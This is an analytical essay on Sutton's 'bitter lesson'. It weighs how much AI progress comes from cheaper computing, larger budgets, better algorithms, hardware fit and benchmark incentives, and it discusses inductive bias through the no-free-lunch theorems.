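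The price of computing fell fastest in the years before Deep Blue's victory. The amount of computing a fixed budget could buy grew 90% a year, making it about 50,000 times as large in 1997 as in 1980. At the current rate of 49%, it would grow less than 1,000-fold in 17 years.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, the remaining growth is 5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.36-fold. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

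ln 5 = ln 1.49 + ln 3.36

1.61 = 0.40 + 1.21

Cheaper computing therefore accounts for 0.40 ÷ 1.61, or about 25%, of the growth in logarithmic terms. Higher spending accounts for nearly all of the rest. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.36 in the calculation.

The 25% is approximate, partly because the two growth rates cover different periods. Epoch AI's range for price-performance is 1.36 to 1.66, and its range for training compute is fourfold to sixfold. Combining the extremes gives a share between 17% and 37%. An earlier Epoch estimate, that the price-performance of GPUs for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, gives a share of 21%.

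At the current rate, training compute grows 3,125-fold in five years. Over the same period, a developer with a fixed budget would get only a sevenfold increase from cheaper chips, and would need about 20 years to reach a 3,125-fold increase.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into three sources. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast (about 27% of the growth), developers used 1.69 times as many of them (41%), and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long (33%). A faster chip doesn't make computing cheaper by the same factor if the chip also costs more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation.

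Spending was already the main source of growth in training compute before language models became a large business. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. This period includes the rise of deep learning in vision and speech, the most recent part of the history Sutton describes.

Sutton's explanation therefore needs another step for these years. Falling prices give everyone more compute for the same money, but a 3.5-fold yearly rise in spending requires somebody to expect a return. They most likely expected one because general methods kept improving with more compute. On this account, how well a method uses compute matters more than the price of compute.

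Falling prices still mattered because they made the first demonstrations affordable. In 2012 a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs won a major image-recognition contest, and that success attracted much of the later investment. A similar network would have been far too expensive to train in 1990.

### How much of the improvement compute explains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of systems' performance and computing power use in five fields, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The share of variation explained is the proportion of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

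| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather prediction | Error in temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead | About −0.3°F | 73–94% | 18–22 per forecast length |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
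| Oil exploration | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

An Elo rating measures playing strength, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80% against them. In all five fields, each further gain of the same size required ten times as much compute. Steady progress on a fixed budget is therefore possible only if computing gets exponentially cheaper.

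The evidence is much weaker for the last two fields. Only five of around 200 protein-folding papers gave enough information to estimate compute. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its records looked unreliable. They also removed the long-term trend from BP's results because the easiest drilling sites had already been used up. The 85% therefore applies only to the variation that remained.

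Even the chess figure does not show that compute caused 88% of the improvement. If programmers improve their methods steadily while machines get steadily faster, both gains appear in the fitted line as an effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use the machines. They also cite a calculation that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, with far less computing power than Deep Blue. Software must therefore have contributed much more than the remaining 12%.

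They cite experiments within the fields as evidence that compute was a cause. The US weather agency, for example, can test a proposed computer by running its current one for longer and seeing whether the forecasts improve. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it does not show how much of the historical improvement came from compute.

Their cost figures also help to separate the effect of falling prices from that of higher spending. The compute used in chess grew by 38% a year on average, while price-performance for chess systems improved by about 48%, so cheaper computing could account for all the long-term growth. The same is true of Go. But the cost of chess systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and the cost of Go systems reached a new peak in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's victories came earlier than they otherwise would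 have because their budgets were unusually large.

Weather prediction is a difficult case for Sutton's explanation. Traditional forecasting programs use engineered knowledge, physicists' equations for the atmosphere, and they improved for decades as computers got faster. The US weather agency's average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Faster machines let forecasters divide the atmosphere into smaller blocks and run each forecast many times with slightly different starting conditions. Cheap computing can therefore favour engineered knowledge when that knowledge is accurate and a machine can apply it in finer detail. Learned models have recently beaten the physical ones on many measures, but they train on records that physical models helped to produce.

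### Where better algorithms did more

An algorithm that solves the same problem in fewer steps has the same effect as a faster machine, and in some tasks better algorithms have mattered more than faster machines. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) compared the two using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It grouped algorithms into 113 families, each for one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network.

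For each family, they calculated how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps for n items and a new one needs n log₂ n:

| Items (n) | Old algorithm: n² | New algorithm: n log₂ n | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33-million-fold |

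Better algorithms helped more on larger problems in the data. For problems with a thousand items, 18% of the algorithm families improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. Nearly half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The largest improvements were mostly on problems that had been impossible to solve in practice until someone found a better approach.

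Nielsen gives another example, factoring, which is the task of finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger one. Mathematicians' understanding of numbers contributed far more to progress there than Moore's law did. This counts against the strongest reading of Sutton's essay, that only computation matters in the long run. It is weaker evidence about perception or language, because Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer to a mathematically defined problem, and nobody has a mathematical definition of, for example, a good conversation.

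Better algorithms and cheaper computing also reinforce each other. In 2006 Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing many simulated games from it and concentrates on the moves that do best. Playing strength rose significantly, and the new algorithm made supercomputers worth using, so the developers of MoGo ran it on them in 2008. Such inventions may partly explain why compute alone accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go performance.

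Language models have improved in both ways too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year would account for only 17% to 25% of the decline in logarithmic terms. Better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins could all have contributed to the rest. But the paper also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, even as existing abilities became cheaper.

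### Methods that suit the available chips

The cost of computing fell more for some methods than for others. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran slowly on the computers available then. They spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations. GPUs, which companies developed for video games, turned out to do this very well.

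The price of computing fell unevenly, according to Coyle and Hampton's figures. From 2005 to 2015, CPU performance per dollar grew 29% a year on one benchmark of total work, but only 15% a year on a measure of single-task speed. Manufacturers were putting several processors on each chip because they could no longer make one processor much faster. A program that had to finish each step before starting the next gained much less from this than one that could divide up its work. After 2015, GPUs also improved much faster per dollar than CPUs.

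Besides its better scaling exponent, the transformer has another advantage over the LSTM. It can process all the words of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Two methods that need the same number of operations can therefore take very different amounts of time and money.

Once a method succeeds, companies design hardware for it. Google developed TPUs (tensor processing units) specifically for the calculations in neural networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objected that such chips are tied to particular network designs, so a new kind of problem may need new hardware. If he is right, a promising method could lose for years because nobody makes a chip for it.

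The falling price of computing is therefore partly a result of the success of neural networks as well as a cause of it. This complicates Sutton's explanation, in which computing gets cheaper regardless of what AI researchers do.

But suitable hardware does not guarantee success. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers built for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, but ordinary workstations soon overtook them. Expert systems also ran on standard machines during the decades when CPUs were improving fastest. Hooker's argument explains the timing of neural networks' success better than it explains why engineered knowledge stalled.

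### Brooks's objection and what happened next

Brooks also argued that Sutton was relying on a trend that was ending. He wrote that, according to some computer architects, the time to double the computation on a single chip was rising from one year to 20. He added that faster chips now used more power, because Dennard scaling had broken down around 2006. Until then, shrinking a chip's components had also reduced the power each one used, so manufacturers could add more without making the chip hotter. Brooks cited self-driving cars, whose computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

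Nielsen considers the same objection without naming Brooks. He expects Moore's law to decline gradually over several decades and the bitter lesson to weaken with it. But he guesses that computing power per unit of cost might still increase a millionfold or more. He expects this to come from specialized chips, stacking components in three dimensions and better manufacturing.

Brooks was close to right about CPUs but wrong about the chips that matter most for AI. From 2015 to 2022, CPU price-performance grew at a rate that would double it in about 21 years, although Brooks's figure was for computation per chip rather than per dollar. The performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled roughly every year and a half since the mid-2000s, and the price-performance of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years.

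At 49% a year, Nielsen's millionfold increase would take about 35 years, which fits his "next few decades". At 21% a year, the GPU rate from 2015 to 2022, it would take about 74 years. Three years of data are too few to tell which rate will last. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the measured growth rate depends strongly on the dates chosen.

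The figures also reflect profit margins. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch used what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and Nvidia's selling price for the GB300. Competition could reduce margins and make computing cheaper for buyers even if chips stopped improving.

### Limits on further growth

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if spending keeps rising too. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion today, a run would cost about $525 billion in five years. Epoch AI puts the industry's total capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

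The largest developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If one developer's largest training run uses 10% of the available compute and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles each year and reaches 100% in a little over three years. After that, the run can grow only as fast as the total.

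If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, cheaper computing would account for about 44% of the growth, because spending would be rising more slowly. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, and the 625-fold increase in the worked crossover example would take 16 years instead of four.

Developers also have little room left to lengthen training runs. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that are unlikely to be worthwhile, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so without further lengthening, developers would have to use even more chips to maintain that pace.

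Those chips need electricity. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power use, roughly the consumption of a million US homes, and a centre of that size takes about two years to build. Brooks's warning about power has therefore proved more accurate than his warning about chip speed, although the need for power has so far made growth more expensive without stopping it.

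Memory is a less obvious limit. The size and speed of the memory attached to data-centre GPUs have taken about three years or more to double, twice as long as the GPUs' calculating speed. A network's parameters have to travel from memory to the processor, which sits idle if they arrive too slowly. Epoch's price-performance figures use each chip's theoretical peak performance, so they may overstate what buyers gain in practice.

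Training with more compute also requires more data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase a language model's parameters and its training text in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text must grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Over five years that is a 56-fold increase, and people do not write new text nearly that fast. Developers can generate data instead, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but many other subjects have no such test.

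Despite these limits, Epoch AI says current trends look set to continue through 2030. That is plausible for the next few years, but it depends on companies continuing to invest far more each year, which is much less reliable than the 70-year fall in computing prices behind Sutton's argument.

### Whether the returns to scale are falling

Even if compute keeps growing, developers might gain less performance from it. Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Part of her evidence is that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. She credits better data, better training after the main run and more computation while a model is answering. She concludes that simply making models larger is no longer the most promising approach.

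One such comparison is between Meta's Llama 3 8B and the older Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But parameter count is a poor measure of compute. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model used about a fifth as much training compute. The improvement is still impressive, but much smaller than the difference in size suggests.

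The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, also provides good evidence against a general slowdown in recent AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by six points a year. These gains are weak evidence about the return to compute, however, because training methods changed at the same time.

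Each additional operation has always improved performance less than the one before. Thompson and colleagues found that each equal gain required ten times as much compute as the last, even in the decades when general methods were outperforming engineered knowledge. To show that this pattern has changed, Hooker would need evidence that a tenfold increase in compute now achieves less than it used to when the training method and data are held fixed. A new model that beats an old one with less compute shows that methods have improved, but giving the new method more compute might have helped just as much.

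The shift she describes is also compatible with the bitter lesson. A model that spends more computation trying out and checking possible answers is using a form of search, and one that learns from which answers were correct is using reinforcement learning. Developers who move compute from larger models to these methods are still relying on search and learning.

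## Why researchers keep engineering knowledge in

By the 1970s anyone who worked with computers could see that they were getting cheaper, yet researchers in one field after another kept writing their own knowledge into programs. The pressures on researchers may explain this choice, and because those pressures are similar across fields, they may also explain why the pattern recurred. They cannot explain why the programs lost to general methods, because a grant committee can encourage a researcher to write phoneme rules but doesn't affect how many words the finished program recognizes.

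Cyc's staff worked on the system for decades and it still stalled, so short-term pressure is a poor explanation for its failure.

### Projects that end before the payoff

In Sutton's essay, the main incentive to engineer knowledge in is that a large increase in computing takes slightly longer to arrive than a typical project lasts. A team that relies on that increase may have little to show when its funding ends.

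The crossover example from the statistical argument shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a project lasts three years and compute doubles every two years. Compute then grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the two errors at the end are:

engineered method: 0.10 + 0.20 × 2.8^(−0.25) = 0.25

general method: 0.02 + 0.60 × 2.8^(−0.25) = 0.48

At this rate, the general method takes about 19 years to overtake the engineered one, so a researcher who needs a good result after three years should choose the engineered method, and so should the next researcher. If six three-year projects followed one another, the engineered method would be ahead at the end of each, though by the end of the sixth its lead would be only 0.142 to 0.146. Each choice would be reasonable, but the field would have spent 18 years on the method that eventually loses.

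If compute grows fivefold a year, the engineered method leads by only 0.16 to 0.20 after three years and loses its lead a year later. This timing is closer to Sutton's "slightly longer time than a typical research project". The slower rate better fits the 20-year gap between chess and Go.

The general method shows early promise, as its error falls by 0.14 in the first three years while the engineered method's falls by 0.05. A funder who rewarded improvement rather than the best current system would therefore prefer the general method. Rewarding improvement is also risky, however, because a bad method often has easy mistakes to correct and may stop improving once they are gone.

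Engineering knowledge in can also help a researcher's career, even if the method later disappears. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, observes that many lasting careers in the field began in areas that are now forgotten. For example, some machine translation researchers built explicit models of grammar and meaning, and their publications had already helped their careers by the time neural translation made those models unnecessary.

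Somebody also has to develop the general method while it still performs worse than systems with engineered knowledge. That person goes through years of unimpressive results, and once the method works, everyone else can copy it from the published papers. A field can therefore put too little work into general methods even if all its members expect them to perform better eventually.

This argument depends on the engineered method being ahead when projects end, which Sutton's histories do not document. Where it was not ahead, the length of projects cannot explain why researchers chose it.

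### Attachment to a method

Sutton's other explanation is psychological, and it is based on his impressions rather than measurements. He says researchers tried to make systems work the way they thought their own minds worked, and found this satisfying. Nielsen, also giving his impressions, describes a similar error. He says people like to understand things from first principles, so they can assume that a problem they would enjoy understanding and programming is best solved that way.

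Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, measured how scientists responded when deep learning took over machine learning. They followed the 20-year careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before. They date the change to AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest. Until then, many researchers had considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant.

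Scientists who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. Scientists whose new work stayed closer to their old work published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. Most scientists made only moderate changes, even though impact per author kept rising as people moved further from their earlier topics.

Practical incentives could produce this pattern even without emotional attachment. Retraining takes time, and a scientist who retrains publishes less at first. Bao and colleagues also cite research showing that grant panels mark down novel proposals, though novel work often fares better at journals. A scientist could therefore understand that the field was changing and still have good reasons not to switch. Successful scientists are also not always slow to accept new ideas. In geology, senior scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner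 than their juniors did.

The study's setting also limits its support for Sutton. Deep learning mostly displaced other statistical learning methods, which are also general methods in his sense, and experts in those methods were slow to leave them. Attachment therefore seems to slow any change of method. It would favour engineered knowledge in particular only if people were more attached to their understanding of a task than to their other skills. Sutton's remark about satisfaction suggests that they are, but the study did not test this.

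Some researchers may also have wanted to build machines that think as people do, not just machines that perform well. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a reply to Sutton's essay, argues that early AI researchers chose chess because they thought a machine could master it only by thinking like a person. A program that won by brute force met the measurable target but did not achieve the original aim.

The essay compares this with a Facebook experiment in which two programs negotiated over how to divide a set of items. The researchers wanted the programs to learn to communicate in English, but the programs learned to score well without it. If chess researchers were studying human thought, their disappointment in 1997 was not just poor sportsmanship. This defence does not cover speech recognition or computer vision, where the essay accepts that the measure and the goal were the same.

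### How benchmarks reward hand-made gains

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing methods. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it has four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset divided into training and test examples, a way of scoring, and a public ranking. A researcher who reaches the top of the ranking has a result that reviewers can easily recognize.

If a benchmark fixes the training data and competing groups have similar computers, the results can't show how much a general method would gain from more data or computing power. Researchers can improve their scores only by changing the design of their systems. A system built on a strong assumption about the task can then score best even if the assumption is partly wrong.

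Reviewers strengthen this incentive. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe common complaints in peer review, such as a paper's failure to test its method on a particular dataset or achieve the best score. They worry that this makes research too incremental, because a completely new approach will at first struggle against carefully tuned, established methods.

Researchers may even be competing for gains that do not exist. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Image search and face verification use it. The field's papers differed mainly in their loss functions, the formulas that penalize a network for misplacing images. Many claimed to improve on the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, by more than 100%.

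Musgrave and colleagues found several reasons to doubt these claims:

- Papers compared methods that used different underlying networks. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a network that was already 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than its competitors' network before any of the new training.
- Most papers tuned their methods on the test images, so their reported scores were too high.
- Many papers copied low scores for the older methods from earlier work, although those scores appear to have come from a poor implementation.

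They then tested 14 methods under the same conditions, using the same network for each, tuning it without the test images, and averaging its results over ten training runs. The table shows how often the closest match to a test image belonged to the right category. The results after training combine the outputs of four networks.

| Images | Before this training | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 methods |
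|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 51.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% (contrastive loss) |
| Cars (Cars196) | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% (CosFace, 2018) |
| Online products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% (ArcFace, 2019) |

New loss functions had added at most about four percentage points over thirteen years, and nothing on birds by this measure. CosFace and ArcFace came from research on faces, which metric learning papers had consistently left out of their comparisons.

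In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about language models. They rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in a single codebase, starting from a transformer with 223 million parameters, and kept the training settings fixed. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were generally small changes, such as a new activation function, or designs that had more parameters or ran more slowly. Some of the successful modifications had originated in the codebase the team used.

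Fixed settings might have put some of the modifications at a disadvantage. To check this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer. The best reduced its error score from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.18. They also contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the team's implementations were correct.

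A newer set of modifications did little better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 of them with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 tests, such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Six modifications appeared to help, but only two of the gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One of the two then repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. The researchers chose the modifications to cover several types, so the success rate may not apply to all published ones.

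Their measurements also show how easily a false gain can arise. When they trained the standard transformer three times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. If a researcher tried ten modifications that had no effect, once each, and published the best result, that score would on average be about 0.32 points above the standard transformer's true average. Small false improvements could therefore fill the literature without anyone cheating.

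The choice of test can also affect which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues reanalysed the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Six different models came first, depending on which of the 70 possible sets of four tasks they used.

These studies show that researchers can get credit for hand-designed changes whether or not the changes help. None of the studies tested engineered knowledge in the strict sense, since a loss function contains no facts about birds. But if speech and vision researchers before deep learning also got credit for changes that didn't help, some of the short-term gains that Sutton attributes to engineered knowledge may not have been real.

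### When benchmarks helped general methods

Benchmarks have also helped general methods win. DARPA made shared tests the norm in the research it funded, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that this encouraged the shift from symbolic AI to machine learning. In these tests, all the teams work on the same task with the same data, and the teams' systems are compared using a common score. Speech and language researchers call this the common task method, and the linguist Mark Liberman and the computer scientist Kenneth Church have both written about its role in their field.

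Such a test scores a recognizer only by how many mistakes it makes, whether it is based on a careful account of the vocal tract or on statistics alone. This removes one advantage of engineered knowledge, that its builders can explain why it ought to work.

Image recognition is a similar example. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, the competition held on the ImageNet dataset from 2010 to 2017 became a striking showcase for deep learning. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points better than earlier systems. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was a lot of stigma around deep learning, and that minds started to change only after results on a widely understood benchmark. He thinks acceptance might have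 taken many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet.

These cases are consistent with the complaint that benchmarks reward hand-made gains. A benchmark rewards whichever method performs better on the day of the test. That is the engineered method until the general one overtakes it, often so clearly that even hostile researchers have to take notice. The rules also affect which method wins. ImageNet supplied a large training set and did not limit computing, so a network trained on two gaming GPUs could win. A contest with a few hundred training images might have delayed that result for years.

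Once general methods lead, benchmarks can entrench them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson, who studied the history of benchmarking, that narrow benchmarks were partly to blame for the rapid decline of several alternatives to deep learning after about 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Only deep learning could reliably improve its scores through scale. The safest choice for a researcher was therefore to make small improvements to proven methods, as it may also have been when those methods relied on engineered knowledge.

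### Citations in computer vision

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far research followed Sutton's advice and whether other researchers rewarded it. They took about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for each year from 2005 to 2024. Three language models read the titles and abstracts and rated each paper from 0 to 10 on five qualities:

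- learning over engineering
- search over hand-made rules of thumb
- ability to improve with more computation
- generality
- reliance on fundamental principles over imitation of human thought

The ratings became more closely related to citations as deep learning spread. The five ratings together accounted for 3% of the variation in citations, measured on a logarithmic scale, among papers from 2005, 31% among those from 2017 and 18% among those from 2024. Among 2017 papers with the same scores on the other qualities, those rated one point higher for improving with computation tended to have about twice as many citations.

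Not every result fits Sutton's account. Search is one of the two methods he recommends, but from 2016 to 2021, papers that scored higher for search received fewer citations. The ratings overlap heavily, so their separate effects are uncertain.

More fundamentally, no human experts checked the ratings. The three models agreed moderately well on the first four qualities, scoring between 0.57 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they scored only 0.18 on the fifth. Even good agreement would not show that the ratings are accurate, because language models learn from similar texts and can make the same mistakes. They may also recognize a famous paper by its title and rate it higher because they associate it with the success of deep learning.

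The citation counts are also hard to interpret because Yousefi and Collins collected all of them in July 2024. Papers from 2008 that scored well for scalability tended to have more citations, but many of those citations may have come after deep learning made such work fashionable, so the counts don't show what a researcher in 2008 could expect to gain from scalable work. They are better evidence about papers from the deep learning years, when scalable work does seem to have brought more recognition.

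### Rewards for scale

The timing problem has mostly disappeared for large AI companies. They do not have to wait for computing to get cheaper if investors will pay for more of it now, as investors have in recent years. In the crossover example, a developer who can afford 625 times as much compute reaches the crossover point immediately.

Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's account of how this affected OpenAI. OpenAI had neither Google's money nor DeepMind's large staff, so it bet that simple methods would become powerful with enough scale. To raise money from investors for the computing, it added a for-profit company to its nonprofit organization. Branwen points out that OpenAI would have had little to regret if the bet had failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own approach. This fits the finding that less established scientists, who had less to lose by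 abandoning the older methods, adapted faster to deep learning.

A university group on a fixed budget is still in much the same position as the researchers Sutton describes. If compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the group's compute grows only 3.3-fold during a three-year project. In the example, the engineered method then ends with an error of 0.25 and the general method with 0.46. The group has almost as strong an incentive to add knowledge by hand as researchers had when compute doubled every two years.

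Such a group can still run useful experiments. Each of the smaller models in the study by Zhao and colleagues took eight AI accelerators (specialized chips) about 16 hours to train, or 128 accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, training all 20 designs once would cost about $5,000. Each model with 3 billion parameters took about 1,150 accelerator-hours, so the ten that finished training would cost about $23,000. Many university groups could raise that, but few could pay to repeat the comparison at the size of a leading commercial model. The result might be different at that size, since one of the two successful modifications failed after less than a threefold increase in size.

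*First Tragedy, then Parse* gives this imbalance as a reason for pessimism among AI researchers, who saw engineering effort and institutional wealth outstripping new scientific work. Its more hopeful advice is to work on problems that large models make more important, such as evaluating them and understanding what happens inside them. A university group can do this without competing on scale.

The reversal in academic rewards is less complete. Bao and colleagues found that leading conferences increasingly favoured deep learning, so general methods are now in fashion. But *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above small gains on leaderboards, says the field still often judges work by benchmark numbers. An academic can therefore get credit for a hand-made improvement to a general method, even though the field no longer favours hand-made systems.

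The present incentives could lead to the opposite mistake. A company that has hired people for their skill at scaling, and raised money on the promise of it, has reasons to neglect built-in structure even where it would help. It could miss gains like those in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular networks, where the advantage of building in a symmetry grew with compute. Dehghani and colleagues raise the same concern when they ask how much progress the effort and computing spent on a fashionable class of models could have produced if spent on a different one.

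## The assumptions every learning system still contains

Sutton contrasts systems that learn with systems that contain their builders' knowledge. Brooks finds the contrast misleading, because people also put knowledge into systems that learn. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human help, because people now apply their intelligence to designing the network and its training instead of writing rules.

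Brooks's main example is the convolutional network. Suppose one of its filters has learned to respond to a wheel in the lower left of a photograph. The network applies the same filter at every position, so it also responds to a wheel in the upper right, even if no training photograph had one there. The network's designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they built this in rather than leaving the network to learn it from data. Brooks thinks that learning it would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

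That estimate now looks too high, since the Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks on the largest datasets without most of this structure. But it still processes every patch of an image in the same way, which is also a human choice. Brooks's charge also covers the people who label training data, but network design is enough to test whether designers have removed their knowledge from the system or only moved it to a different part.

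### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Training examples alone never determine what a learner should predict about new cases. The learner also needs an inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Inductive bias is different from the bias in the bias-variance formula, which measures an error.

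Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to show why a learner needs such a bias. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried all four cold kinds and the two dull hot ones, and none was tasty. The two bright hot kinds remain untried, and each could be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities.

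| Which of the two remaining kinds are tasty | Mistakes if the learner guesses "neither" | Mistakes if the learner guesses "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| Only the reeking one | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other one | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four possibilities are equally likely, any guess gets half the unseen kinds wrong on average. All four fit the six bowls equally well, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside the data.

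In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that if every possible way of labelling the cases counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data. This is one of the results known as no-free-lunch theorems. Under that assumption, cross-validation, which picks whichever method did best on examples held back from training, is no better on average than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that did worst.

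### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on counting every labelling equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the bowls a learner has tasted carry no information about the rest. Some researchers conclude from the theorem that every problem needs a specially designed method rather than a general one, but that does not follow from a result that rests on this assumption.

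Real data are usually much more compressible than random data, according to Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Random data almost never have a program much shorter than themselves. For a random string of yes/no labels, the chance of compressing it by at least k bits is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of compressing it by 100 bits is less than one in 10^29. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real images and tables, and on most datasets they compressed them far more than would be likely if the labels were random.

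Researchers have found that neural networks prefer simple patterns, even outside the field their designers had in mind. In one experiment, they turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images by making each column a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, which violates convolution's main assumption, but small convolutional networks still predicted the labels well. In another experiment, versions of the language model GPT-2 with random starting values already tended to produce simple sequences before being trained on any text.

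A preference for simplicity can therefore serve many tasks at once, but it may not be the best available assumption for each of them. On the tabular datasets that Teney and colleagues tested, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees.

Goldblum and colleagues recommend giving models preferences that data can override rather than hard restrictions. They combined GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network that does well on small image collections, with a Vision Transformer that does better on a large one, and penalized reliance on the transformer. The combination did well on both the small collections and the large one. Enough evidence can overcome such a preference, so it should not create the error floor that a false restriction does.

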